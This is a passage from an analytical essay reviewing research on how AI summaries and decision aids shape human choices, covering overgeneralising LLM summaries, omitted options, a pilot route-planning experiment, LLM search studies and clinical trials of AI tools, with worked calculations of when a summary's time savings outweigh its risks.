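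Models compare less well with people when they summarise research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten models against the original abstracts and articles to find conclusions that had become broader. A summary might drop a quantity, so that a finding about 75% of the patients in a trial becomes a claim about patients in general. It might replace "the drug reduced pain" with "the drug reduces pain", which sounds true of everyone, not only of the people in the trial. Or it might turn a finding into advice that the source did not give, such as "doctors should prescribe the drug".

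Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this sort. When the researchers asked only for a summary, the number rose to 40 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 46 with DeepSeek, 65 with ChatGPT-4o and 89 with LLaMA 3.3 70B. Claude 2, an older model, produced 19. Newer models tended to generalise more, and asking for accuracy made most of them generalise even more. The four newer models were leading models in early 2025, and their rates differ so much that an average would be a poor guide to any other model.

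Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models with the experts who write for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest of new research for physicians. They describe the models' summaries of medical articles as nearly five times more likely to contain broad conclusions. This figure is an odds ratio (4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70), which exaggerates the difference in probability when the outcome is common. For example, if 30% of the experts' summaries contained a broad conclusion, about 68% of the models' summaries would, a little over twice the share.

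The researchers didn't judge whether the broader conclusions were justified. "The drug reduces pain" may be fair if 20 earlier trials found the same thing. *Generics in science communication* (2026), which examines how scientists, laypeople and language models interpret unqualified claims like this, accepts that a model's broad reading may sometimes be appropriate. DeepSeek-V3.1 often supported its ratings with related findings or an established consensus. But the paper also warns that models may summarise research in terms that the scientists who did it would find misleadingly broad. A reader who asked only for a summary can't tell whether a broad claim is appropriate or misleading without opening the original.

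### Supplier D and the limits of the measures

Neither the framing score nor the opening score would detect that the committee's summary leaves out D. If the file is broadly favourable to the suppliers and the summary is too, the framing label stays positive. The opening score compares only the first and middle thirds of the file, and D's ten pages are at the end, entirely within the final third. The summary probably wouldn't even count as favouring the opening, since it is mostly about B and most of B's pages are in the middle third.

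A simple count would work better. The file covers four suppliers, but the summary mentions three and gives only two of them more than a line. Counting works here because anyone can list the suppliers in advance. It is harder with a patient's notes, where a doctor may not know what to look for. The physician who noticed that Epic's summary had left out a kidney transplant assessment could do so only because they already knew about it.

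A one-page summary of 40 pages has to leave out nearly everything. Most of what it leaves out about B does little harm, because a member who wants to know more can turn to B's pages. Leaving out D altogether is more serious, because a member who doesn't see D in the summary has no reason to look for it.

The summary may have left out D because D came last in the file. On average, the summaries in San Diego most closely resembled the opening of their source, though by small margins. The committee could check by giving the model the same file with D's pages first. If the new summary covers D and drops another supplier, the order of the file determines which supplier the members don't hear about. If D is missing again, the cause is probably the content of its pages, which might be mostly price tables while B's are full of quotable praise.

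D could also lose its chance even if the summary mentions it. Suppose the file describes D as the cheapest supplier, with some late deliveries in its first year, a problem it has since fixed. If the summary mentions only "a history of late deliveries", members may reasonably decide that D isn't worth ten pages of reading. Counting the suppliers in the summary wouldn't reveal the problem, and a three-way label for the whole summary probably wouldn't either.

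## Narrowing: which alternatives people stop examining

A summary that leaves out supplier D does harm only if nobody opens D's pages, and some committee members may open them anyway, out of habit or suspicion. To detect narrowing, a researcher therefore has to compare what people examine with and without the summary. The researcher must decide what to count, but in one respect this is easier than detecting anchoring, because nobody needs to work out how far a judgement should have moved.

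### What to count

The simplest measure is how many options a member opens. A member who reads some of the pages on A and B but none on C and D has opened two of the four. A stricter measure is how many options the member compares. A member who glances at D's first page has opened D, but hasn't compared it with B until they check D's price and delivery record against B's.

The number of sources a person reads is easier to measure, because a browser can log every page they visit, but it is a less direct measure of narrowing. A person may read ten websites that all describe supplier B, or a single table that covers all four suppliers.

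Researchers can also record where a person stopped searching. Some people look at options one at a time and take the first that is good enough, which is called satisficing. If a summary opens with option B, and B meets the committee's requirements, a satisficer stops there, whatever the other 30 pages contain. Doctors do something similar, called premature closure, when they settle on a diagnosis too early.

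Examining fewer options is often sensible. Suppose the contract requires delivery within two weeks, and the summary's one line on C gives its delivery time as six weeks. A member who then skips C's ten pages has screened the options efficiently, because reading them would not change the decision to reject C. A member who never hears of D also considers one fewer option, but might have chosen D after reading its pages.

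Anchoring on one option is a separate problem from narrowing, since a member can overrate supplier B and still read all 40 pages. That member considers all four suppliers but doesn't judge them fairly.

Convergence across people is harder to see because it doesn't show up in any one person's behaviour. Suppose ten committees each have time to examine two suppliers. Without a summary, some examine A and C and others examine B and D, so together they cover all four. With the summary, all ten examine A and B. Counting the options each committee considers would show no change, but C and D can no longer win a contract.

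### Thirty pilots and four storms

The most detailed count of options in a decision comes from an aviation study, *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994), which examined how computer-generated plans change the alternatives people explore. Thirty pilots from eight major airlines, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, decided what an aircraft should do about bad weather ahead. The computer offered them recommendations, not summaries.

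Every pilot had a map showing the current weather and a forecast for one hour ahead, and could compare up to four routes by fuel, distance and arrival time. Each pilot used one of three randomly assigned versions of the route planner, with ten pilots per version. With the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes by clicking on navigation points, and the computer worked out the fuel and timing. The constraints version added a route finder, which gave the shortest route within the limits a pilot set for turbulence and rain. The automatic version had both tools and also displayed a suggested route at the start, based on limits of no turbulence and no rain.

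All 30 pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order. Layton and colleagues sorted the possible routes into classes, such as passing north or south of a storm. They counted a class as explored in detail only if a specific route in that class appeared on the pilot's screen. The table gives the number of pilots out of ten.

| Case | Pilots who | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
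| 1 | explored more than one class of route | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | chose the computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | explored more than one class of route | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | went north, the computer's preferred direction | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | explored more than one class of route | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | chose the computer's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | explored more than one class of route | 6 | 5 | 9 |
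| 4 | went north, the computer's preferred direction | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Case 1 shows narrowing most clearly. A line of thunderstorms blocked a flight out of Portland, and all 30 pilots chose to go north of it. Four of the ten sketching pilots had also tried a southern route, but none of the 20 pilots with a route finder had, a difference that chance would rarely produce. These counts leave out options that pilots considered but didn't draw. For example, one pilot with the automatic version talked about the tailwinds to the south but never created a southern route.

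Six of the sketching pilots also kept further from the storm than the computer's route did. Layton and colleagues attributed this to the process of drawing the route. A pilot who builds a route one leg at a time has to zoom in at the point where the aircraft could either turn towards its destination or carry on past the storm. The close-up showed that turning would take the aircraft near the forecast storm, which prompted pilots to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Eighteen of the 20 pilots with a route finder looked at the computer's route on the national map and thought it looked fine. The researchers hadn't predicted that uncertainty about the weather would matter in Case 1 either.

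The narrower search did no harm here, because all the routes were reasonable. It even saved some fuel, since two of the sketching pilots turned off the original course later than they should have.

In Case 2, pilots could again pass a storm on either side, but the winds made north the better choice. The sketching pilots explored more than the others, although differences this large would arise by chance about 17% of the time. They also made worse choices. Four went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three sketching pilots never looked at the wind map, so they didn't know about the headwinds. The pilots who had a good suggestion considered fewer options and generally chose the better route.

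### A poor suggestion that pilots did check

For Case 3, Layton and colleagues chose a situation in which the computer would suggest a bad route. Storms lay across much of the route from Cheyenne to San Antonio. The program treated the forecast as certain, so it automatically suggested flying east, through a gap between two severe storms that might grow and merge. A western route was better, and the route finder would produce it if a pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain.

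The pilots with the automatic version explored the most. Nine of the ten looked at more than one class of route, compared with five sketching pilots and three with the constraints version, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. This suggests that automatic suggestions don't simply stop people from looking. Yet four of these ten pilots accepted the poor eastern route. Only one pilot in the group had not explored an alternative, so at least three of those four had seen another kind of route on the screen and still chose the computer's.

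Several pilots created the western route, noticed moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight, and rejected it. They found no other option, so they fell back on the eastern route without asking whether the storms beside it might move. Layton and colleagues use Tversky's term "elimination by aspects" for this way of choosing, in which people reject an option on one criterion instead of weighing its overall merits. These pilots would score well on the number of options they opened but badly on the number they compared, because they never put the eastern route through the test they applied to the western one.

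*Enroute Flight Planning* (Smith and McCoy, 1991), an interim report on the experiment, describes a later debriefing in which pilots evaluated the full range of possible routes, including those they hadn't explored. All four pilots who had accepted the automatic suggestion concluded that it was a very poor choice.

The evidence that the automatic suggestion caused the bad choices is weaker than it first appears. Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment", but that compares four pilots with one. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for these choices. By the test they used elsewhere, differences this large among the three groups would arise by chance about 30% of the time.

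The figure for the constraints version is also uncertain. Smith and McCoy reported that none of the first nine pilots using that version chose the bad route, but the final article gives three out of ten. Adding one pilot can't account for the change, so the team presumably reclassified some routes.

Pilots who drew their own routes also overlooked good options. One chose the bad eastern route without any suggestion from the computer. He chose each navigation point in turn to avoid the nearest storm, and never compared the whole eastern route with the western one. Another flew east around the entire storm, which used 24% more fuel than the western route would have.

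In Case 4, a single storm near Dallas was moving slowly north-east. Passing north of it would save three minutes and about 2% of their fuel, and pilots disagreed about whether that was worth it. Nine pilots with the automatic version explored more than one class of route, and seven went north. Neither result differs reliably from those for the other versions.

The combined results of the four cases differ from those of Case 1. Out of 40 decisions per version, pilots explored more than one class of route in 23 with the sketching version, 22 with the automatic version and 13 with the constraints version. The automatic version's unrequested suggestions didn't reduce exploration overall. Pilots explored least with the constraints version, which let them ask the computer for a route when they wanted one. This may be because a route that meets limits you have set yourself feels like your own answer.

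Two features of the experiment make these totals hard to interpret. Pilots with the automatic version began with a route already on the screen, so they seem to have needed only one more route to count as having explored two classes, while the sketching pilots had to draw both. All the pilots also saw the cases in the same order, so the rise in exploration after Case 1 could reflect practice with the automatic version or the greater difficulty of the later storms.

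The team repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes the repeat as identical except for the participants. Drawing on both groups, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) conclude in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* that a computer's suggestion can significantly influence how people assess a situation and evaluate the alternatives if it arrives early in their own evaluation of the problem. This fits Case 3 better than Case 1, because a person can open every option and still judge them all from the computer's starting point.

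Route-planning software can also suggest options that people would have missed. Aerospace America reports that Flyways, a program trained on past data, often shows dispatchers routes they might not have considered, since people tend to stick to familiar ones. The magazine gives no count of the options dispatchers consider with and without the program, but the claim is plausible. In Case 2, one pilot who sketched his own routes went south without drawing the better northern route, which the automatic version would have shown him immediately.

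A committee member with a summary has a harder task than the pilots in one respect, because the member may never have heard of D. The pilots' map showed the whole country, so they all knew that an aircraft could pass a storm on the other side. They may therefore have been more willing to look beyond a suggestion than a reader would be to look beyond a summary.

### Queries, clicks and websites

Experiments with language models have mostly measured how people search, not which options they consider. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked participants to imagine they ran an urban delivery service. In each of five tasks, participants chose between two sport utility vehicles, and the right answer was the one with more cargo space for its length. Each participant was randomly assigned either a conventional search engine, which returned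 links, or a tool based on GPT-3.5, which answered questions in prose. Participants could ask the tool which vehicle was better, so its answers could be recommendations.

People using the language model finished faster and made fewer but more complex queries. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the model's information was correct, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. The researchers included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner in the last task so that everyone would face a likely error. GPT-3.5 tended to give that car's cargo space with the rear seats up, but the task called for the space with them folded down.

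The fall in the number of queries is not evidence of narrowing. Someone comparing the length and cargo space of two cars needs four searches if they look up one fact at a time, but they can get all four facts by asking a language model one question. They then make a quarter as many queries and still consider both cars.

The number of queries people need depends on which web pages are available as well as on the tool. An earlier version of the study, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), reports that people using the conventional search engine needed fewer than four queries on average, and sometimes only one, because many web pages already compare specific pairs of cars. It also acknowledges that real choices usually involve more than two vehicles. Because both options were fixed in advance, neither tool could lead participants to overlook or discover a third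 car.

The Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions' *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making* reports a larger experiment that counted the sources people used. Researchers asked 1,503 Americans to pick the best of three smartphones or three theme parks according to given criteria, and randomly assigned them ChatGPT or Google as their main tool. All of them could visit other websites, but only 12% of ChatGPT users did, compared with 73% of Google users.

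Yet ChatGPT users, who consulted fewer websites, made better choices. In the theme park task, 59% of them found the best park, against 39% of Google users. A random pick from the three parks would be right a third of the time, so Google users did little better than guessing. People can therefore read fewer sources and still decide better, at least when they know the options and the hard part is finding facts about them. The institute describes ChatGPT users as trusting the recommendations without further verification, which left 41% of them with the wrong park.

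Reading fewer sources has a drawback that the theme park task may not reveal. Spatharioti and colleagues point out that a page of search results lets people see where separate sources agree or disagree. Someone who reads only one answer can't make that comparison, and so has less reason to suspect that the cargo space it gives for the 4Runner is wrong.

The research on Google's AI Overviews also measures visits to sources. Agarwal and Sen's experiment shows that overviews reduce clicks, and the Pew data from Chapekis and colleagues are consistent with this. But neither shows whether the missing clicks would have led to new options or to another page about an option the person already knew. Some lost clicks don't narrow anyone's choices, because a user who wants a museum's opening hours, for example, has no alternatives to consider.

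*The Rise of AI Search* comes closer to measuring the options people consider. It reports that people with AI search asked for and took in fewer points of view, though a point of view on a subject isn't an option in a decision. The Trip.com experiment came much closer by counting the hotels that users explored while planning real trips, and the summaries increased that number. The modern evidence fairly consistently shows that people read fewer sources when a machine answers their questions, but it doesn't establish that they usually consider fewer options.

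None of these experiments tests the supplier committee's situation, in which the summary determines which options people know about. Everyone in the car and theme park experiments received the list of options. A better experiment would give two groups the same 40-page file, show the summary to only one group, and record which suppliers' pages each member opened.

### What a missing option costs

In the absence of such an experiment, arithmetic can show how much the answer might matter. Suppose that the best option is missing from the summary in 15% of cases, and that in 30% of those cases the reader looks beyond the summary. Both figures are invented. The chance of missing the best option is then at least:

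chance it is missing from the summary × chance the reader looks no further = 0.15 × 0.70 = 0.105, or 10.5%

This is a minimum because readers who look beyond the summary may still not find the omitted option. If they find it only 60% of the time, the overall chance of missing it rises to 0.15 × (1 − 0.30 × 0.60), or 12.3%. Readers may also pass over the best option when the summary does mention it, for instance because it gets only a line about late deliveries.

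The result depends heavily on how often people look further, which can vary widely even within one group. The same ten pilots with the automatic version explored more than one class of route in none of their ten decisions in one case, four in another, and nine in each of the other two. Putting the lowest and highest of these rates into the formula gives chances of 15% and 1.5%. Using the 12% of ChatGPT users who visited another website would give 13.2%, although visiting a website isn't the same as looking for another option.

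The important measure is how often readers look further when the summary omits the best option, which may differ from how often they look further in general. Readers might check the file if a summary is thin or muddled, but a fluent summary that left out D would give them no similar reason to check.

Whether the time a summary saves is worth the risk depends on the value of that time and the loss from missing the best option. A manager choosing a supplier alone might need 80 minutes to read the 40-page file and two to read the summary. If the manager reads only the summary in 70% of cases and reads both in the other 30%, the average reading time is 26 minutes, which is 54 minutes less than reading the file every time. At 100 an hour, the time saved is worth 90 per decision.

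If the manager would always have found the best supplier by reading the file, the summary adds 10.5 percentage points to the chance of missing it. The break-even point is:

value of time saved / added chance of missing the best option = 90 / 0.105 = about 860

The summary is worth using if missing the best supplier costs less than about 860 on average. For a small order of office chairs, where the best supplier might be 200 cheaper than the one the manager picks, the average loss is only 21, so the summary is worth using. For a contract worth 10 million, where the best supplier might be 1% (100,000) cheaper, the average loss is 10,500, more than a hundred times the value of the time saved.

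People who read a long file also miss things. Suppose a manager working from the file alone would overlook the best supplier in 8% of cases. With the summary, the manager would overlook it in about 10.9% of cases, which is 10.5% plus a small amount for the cases in which the manager turns to the file and still misses it. The summary adds only about 2.9 points, and the break-even point rises to about 3,100.

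The harm from missing an option also depends on how good the next best one is. In the pilots' Case 2, choosing the worse direction added eight minutes and used a little more fuel. In Case 3, it meant flying between two severe thunderstorms. A reader who sees only the summary can't always tell how serious a wrong choice would be, because that depends on an option they haven't seen.

In the calculation, looking further means reading the whole file, but the manager could read just D's ten pages in 20 minutes, or check the contents page in one minute. Such a short look takes so little time that it would be worthwhile for almost any important decision. It works only if the file has a contents page and the manager thinks of checking it. Layton and colleagues warn that even people who receive several suggestions may fixate on them and overlook a better option that the computer missed.

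### Many readers of one summary

A committee has more chances than a lone manager to notice that a supplier is missing. If each of five members looked beyond the summary 30% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that nobody looked would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The committee would then miss the best option in at least 2.5% of cases instead of 10.5%.

Real members are unlikely to act so independently, because they have all read the same page. Whatever makes it seem complete to one will probably make it seem complete to the rest. Skitka's pairs of students did no better than students working alone, so extra readers could help much less than calculated.

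Shared summaries also concentrate mistakes across organisations. Suppose ten committees choose among the same suppliers, each with a 10.5% chance of missing the best one, so that on average about one committee misses it. If each committee has its own summary, and the gaps in those summaries are unrelated, seven or more will almost never miss it together. If all ten read the same summary, it omits the best supplier 15% of the time, and when it does, an average of seven committees overlook that supplier. Overall, seven or more miss it together about 10% of the time. The average number of mistakes is the same, but with a shared summary a good supplier can lose most of its customers at once.

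Convergence is harder to measure when people have to invent the options, as they do when naming a product. With no fixed list of options to count, a researcher may have to measure how similar the finished ideas are. That similarity is only a rough guide to the options people considered, because ten people who submit similar names may each have thought of 20 very different ones.

The pilots' choices in Case 1 are a clearer example, because researchers could see both the routes and the alternatives. In each of the two groups with a route finder, nine of the ten pilots flew the same route, so two pilots picked at random from one group would match 80% of the time. For the sketching pilots, the figure is at most 38%, even if all six of the more cautious northern routes count as identical. The route shared by 18 of the 20 pilots with a route finder passed closer to the storm. Nobody was harmed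 in the simulator, but if the storm had moved north, it would have hit nearly all of them.

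## Decision quality in trials and in clinics

The pilots' storm cases showed that people can choose well after exploring only a few options, and that exploring many doesn't always stop them from accepting a poor suggestion. Researchers therefore can't judge decisions by counting the options people considered, and need a separate way to tell good decisions from bad ones.

### An independent standard

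Measuring decision quality requires a standard that doesn't depend on the AI's output, such as the full cost of a supplier committee's contract. For a diagnosis, the standard could be a biopsy result or the judgement of specialists who never saw the AI's suggestion. If a hospital instead checks prescriptions against the same AI summaries its doctors read, and a summary omits a patient's kidney disease, a prescription for a drug that damages the kidneys will pass the check.

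Researchers often measure how far people agree with the machine, which is easier than measuring the quality of their decisions. But agreement is high both when the machine is right and when it is wrong and nobody notices. In *Evaluating hospital course summarization*, a study of 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York, residents (doctors in specialist training) edited pairs of summaries of patients' hospital stays, one written by a physician and one by a language model, without knowing which was which. They changed a smaller percentage of the model's text. Yet senior physicians found more inaccuracies in the model's drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. A hospital that took light editing as a sign of accuracy would have wrongly rated the model as more accurate than the physicians. The residents had no label to defer to,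 so they may have changed less of the model's text because it was well written.

People's confidence in their work isn't a reliable guide to its quality. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested a tool that searches and summarises patient records at Duke University's health system. Staff thought they had performed slightly worse with the tool than without it, but senior physicians who didn't know which work had been done with the tool gave the tool-assisted work slightly higher scores on average.

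Saving time is a real benefit, but a faster decision can be a worse one, and tools tend to save the most time when nobody checks them. In a pilot study, *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of cases and found the summary insufficiently thorough in 45%. The pilot didn't clearly show that the tool reduced their mental effort. People also misjudge how much time they save. TechTarget reports on a study of AI-written discharge summaries in which more than 65% of clinicians thought they had saved time, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary. The measured average saving was 2.9 minutes, which was not statistically significant.

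### How often an aid can fail and still help

Skitka's flight simulator had an independent standard for correct responses, so her results can show how often an aid could fail before people would do better without it.

On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, it raised the share of correct responses from about 82% to 94%, a gain of 12.7 percentage points. On the 12 events where it failed, it lowered the share from 98.6% to 47.0%, a loss of 51.6 points. If the aid fails on a fraction f of events, its average effect is:

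effect = (1 − f) × 12.7 − f × 51.6

The effect is zero when:

f = 12.7 / (12.7 + 51.6) = 0.198, or about one event in five

In the experiment, f was 0.12, which gives an effect of 5.0 points, the aided students' actual lead.

The threshold depends on how the aid fails. The aid could fail on about 25% of events before it did more harm than good if every failure were a missing announcement, but on only about 16% if every failure were a wrong instruction, because wrong instructions did more damage. Skitka's lenient scoring of the unreported events also affects the threshold. If the unaided students were really no more accurate on the 12 failures than on the other 88 events, the loss shrinks to about 35 points and the threshold rises to 27%.

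In all these figures, every mistake counts equally. But an aid may be most likely to fail on unusual events, which may also be the ones that matter most. If mistakes on events where the aid failed were twice as harmful as other mistakes, the limit would drop to 11%. The aid in the experiment, which failed on 12% of events, would then have done slightly more harm than good.

Like the thresholds for the prescribing alerts, these limits assume that people check equally often however reliable the aid is. A very reliable aid could make people check less, and so catch fewer of its mistakes, but still improve their results. For example, if an aid failed on only 2% of events, and students had stopped looking at the gauges and got every one of those events wrong, it would still raise their overall accuracy by about 10 points.

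The threshold is higher when people do badly on their own. That is why the prescribing alerts could be wrong in more than half of cases and still help students miss fewer unsafe drugs. Similarly, a committee that would only skim the 40-page file can benefit from a worse summary than a committee that would read every page.

It is hard to estimate how often summaries fail. In comments on 147 of Epic's chart summaries, Kahl and colleagues found 46 reports of omitted information and five of invented information. The failure rate, as the formula defines it, may be lower than the 31% these omissions suggest, because some of the missing details would not have changed any decision, or higher, because physicians could report only the gaps they noticed.

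### Physicians with GPT-4

In late 2023, Goh and colleagues tested whether a language model improves diagnosis by randomly assigning 50 American physicians to use either GPT-4 and their usual references or the references alone. The model could recommend a diagnosis, so this was not a test of summaries. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases drawn from real patients. The cases had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. Graders who didn't know each physician's group scored the answers on the same points as in the trial in Pakistan, from possible diagnoses to next steps.

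In the trial, physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so a worthwhile benefit is still possible. Physicians with GPT-4 were 82 seconds faster per case, but this difference could also be due to chance.

GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Physicians who copied its answers would probably have scored close to that, so those with access to GPT-4 seem to have given good advice too little weight, if they received it. All 22 surviving transcripts show that they used the model. But the researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 before testing it alone, while the physicians had no such help and may have received worse answers. The scoring may also have favoured a model that completes every field over a physician working under time pressure. GPT-4 scored an estimated 16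 points higher than the unaided physicians, but this estimate is imprecise (2 to 30) because it comes from only three runs through the six cases.

These results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what models can do, but they are still informative about people. In the trial in Pakistan, errors planted in a model's advice lowered physicians' scores, so bad advice can apparently harm physicians' judgement even if good advice fails to improve it.

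In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) found a much larger benefit when physicians answered before seeing GPT-4's response. Fifty physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman. They answered four multiple-choice questions about the patient's risk and treatment. After each answer, they read a prepared response from GPT-4 or questioned GPT-4 themselves, and could then change their answer.

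Accuracy, measured against published medical evidence, rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the Black woman. On average, physicians in both groups answered about 0.7 more of the four questions correctly. Many of the improvements came on the first question. Only 12% of physicians initially gave the correct answer, which was to send the patient to the emergency department, while 62% chose a stress test within two to three days and 26% asked the patient to come back in a week.

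No group had a second chance to answer without GPT-4, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. GPT-4 also had an advantage unrelated to its reasoning. It couldn't view the heart tracing, so the researchers gave it a written description that named a subtle abnormality. The physicians had to spot it themselves, and some missed it. The researchers doubt that this explains the benefit, because the patient's standard risk score would fall in the same category with or without the abnormality. But a physician who had missed it could still have changed their mind after reading about it.

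When the researchers repeated the first question with the May 2024 version of ChatGPT, it sometimes recommended the stress test instead, which was the wrong answer most physicians in the study had started with. The newer version might have confirmed their mistake, and a researcher who measured only agreement would have counted this as a success.

The same article cites a randomised trial on treatment decisions and risk assessment in which a language model did improve physicians' performance. Even there, physicians who used the model did no better than the model alone.

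### When a person and an AI do worse than one of them alone

This pattern also appears outside medicine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The difference in Hedges' g, a measure almost identical to Cohen's d, was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Collins cites this meta-analysis to argue that people follow algorithms too little.

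In Goh's 2024 trial, physicians with GPT-4 did slightly better than those without it but much worse than GPT-4 alone. Doing worse than the AI alone doesn't mean that people decide worse with an AI than without one. A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors a tool needs to compare doctors with and without it, and the comparison with the tool alone matters if the hospital is considering letting the tool decide.

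Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people and AI helped when people were better at the task than the AI, and hurt when the AI was better. Suppose an AI chooses correctly between two answers in 90 of 100 cases, and a person overrides it in ten. If the person picks those ten at random, the AI will have been right in about nine of them. To improve on the AI alone, the person must correct a mistake in at least six of the ten, and someone who is worse at the task than the AI may struggle to do that.

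*AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates this work using AI agents that find the experiments, extract their results and combine them, with little human involvement. It estimates the shortfall at −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) among experiments that also tested the AI alone. This interval overlaps the earlier one, so it isn't good evidence that the problem has grown. A larger shortfall would not be surprising, though, if AI systems now outperform people on more of the tasks that researchers choose. The agents may also have misread some experiments, and a person would have to check the original articles to find those mistakes.

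Neither average applies directly to summaries. An AI that only summarises the committee's file doesn't choose a supplier, so it has no decision to compare with the committee's. The useful comparison is between committees with and without the summary.

### Referral reports in two Chinese hospitals

A trial in working clinics in western China comes closer to that comparison. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot called PreA interviewed patients on a phone for about three and a half minutes and wrote a report for the specialist they were about to see. The report combined a summary of the patient's history with preliminary diagnoses, suggested tests and treatment advice. Researchers randomly assigned which of the 2,069 patients used PreA, and the same 111 specialists saw patients with and without reports.

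The specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each PreA report, compared with four seconds on the ordinary form, which gave only the patient's age and sex. The average consultation fell from 4.41 to 3.14 minutes. Including reading time, the specialists' total time per patient fell by about 24%.

To see whether specialists were adopting PreA's assessments, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish 576 of their notes on patients with reports from 300 on patients without them. They measured its success with the F1 score:

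F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.57 (P = 0.81). Precision is the share of notes labelled as PreA-assisted that really were, and recall is the share of PreA-assisted notes that the classifier found. Labelling the notes by coin toss would also give an F1 of 0.57, from a precision of 576/876, or 0.66, and a recall of 0.5.

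This is good evidence against wholesale copying. Raters judged PreA's reports to be much more complete and appropriate than the specialists' notes, many of which were blank in places. Specialists who copied the reports would have written fuller notes, and the classifier could probably have learned to recognise them. But the researchers had tried to prevent copying by showing the reports only on the patient's phone. Specialists who could paste a report into the record might behave differently.

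The result does less to rule out subtler influence, because each report was about a different patient. Suppose PreA persuades a specialist to diagnose asthma in one patient and bronchitis in another, when the specialist would otherwise have done the reverse. Both diagnoses are as common in the notes as before, so the classifier has no pattern to find. The separate comparisons of diagnoses, tests and treatments have the same weakness, because they compared how many of each the specialists recorded, and two groups can order the same number of tests but different ones. Specialists may also have picked up habits from PreA's reports and used them with patients who had no report, which would make the two sets of notes more alike.

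Of the 111 specialists, 72 called PreA useful or very useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its diagnostic suggestions as one of its most valuable features. The suggestions therefore probably affected at least some of their decisions.

PreA's diagnoses agreed with the specialists' in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in at most 5.7%. In the rest, the specialist recorded no diagnosis. Where the specialist did record one, agreement was at least 92%. This could mean that PreA influenced the specialists or that both reached the same diagnosis independently. A better trial would have PreA interview every patient but withhold half of the reports from the specialists. If agreement were 92% when specialists saw the report and 80% when they didn't, the reports would account for the 12-point difference.

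Even that trial would not show whether the reports improved diagnosis, because nobody independently established what was wrong with the patients. The raters compared the quality of reports and notes only where the two agreed or the specialist had left a blank. They left out disagreements, which would have been the most informative about who was right.

### Chart summaries and the patient record

*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) tested summaries that made no recommendation. Eight physicians each reviewed the records of eight patients with heart failure and answered 19 questions about each patient's history. For some patients they had only the record, and for others they also had a language model's summary with references to the original notes.

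Physicians answered 86.7% of questions correctly when they had a summary and 88.1% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study's abstract instead reports 88.0% with summaries and 86.4% without, because it compares questions for which physicians chose to use the summary with questions for which they relied on the record. Physicians probably turned to the record when the summary was unclear or didn't contain the answer, so the two sets of questions may not have been equally hard. The first comparison is fairer because the researchers decided when a summary was available.

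Summaries had no detectable effect on accuracy, but the study was too small to rule out a modest one. If the completed questionnaires are independent, the reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly 5.5 points worse to 2.7 better. Average time fell from 10.3 to 9.5 minutes, which was also not statistically significant.

Physicians who had a summary relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions, but the share varied by topic. It was 82.7% for questions about heart procedures and 27.6% for questions about reasons not to prescribe ACE inhibitors, a common class of heart drugs. This variation looks more like choosing the right source for each question than like automation bias, although the study couldn't show whether the physicians always chose well.

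The test may have favoured the summaries, because Verma and colleagues gave the model a list of the details that matter in heart failure and then asked physicians about the patient's history of heart failure. A summary made from such a list could omit a new breast lump without lowering a physician's score. The physicians also looked up facts and didn't decide on any treatment.

The Scout trial was larger and covered more kinds of work. Twenty doctors, nurses and other staff in seven specialties each completed ten cases, five with Scout and five with the record alone. Their tasks included preparing a patient's information for a meeting of cancer specialists. Scout could search the record and write summaries with links to the original text, and the staff had to check its output. They took 6.0 minutes per case with Scout and 9.7 without it.

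Gao and colleagues tested whether this speed reduced quality. They used a non-inferiority test, which determines whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance, in this case half a point on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Quality | Average difference with Scout | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +0.84 | 0.44 to 1.24 |
| Accuracy | +0.20 | −0.20 to 0.61 |
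| Relevance | +0.05 | −0.33 to 0.43 |

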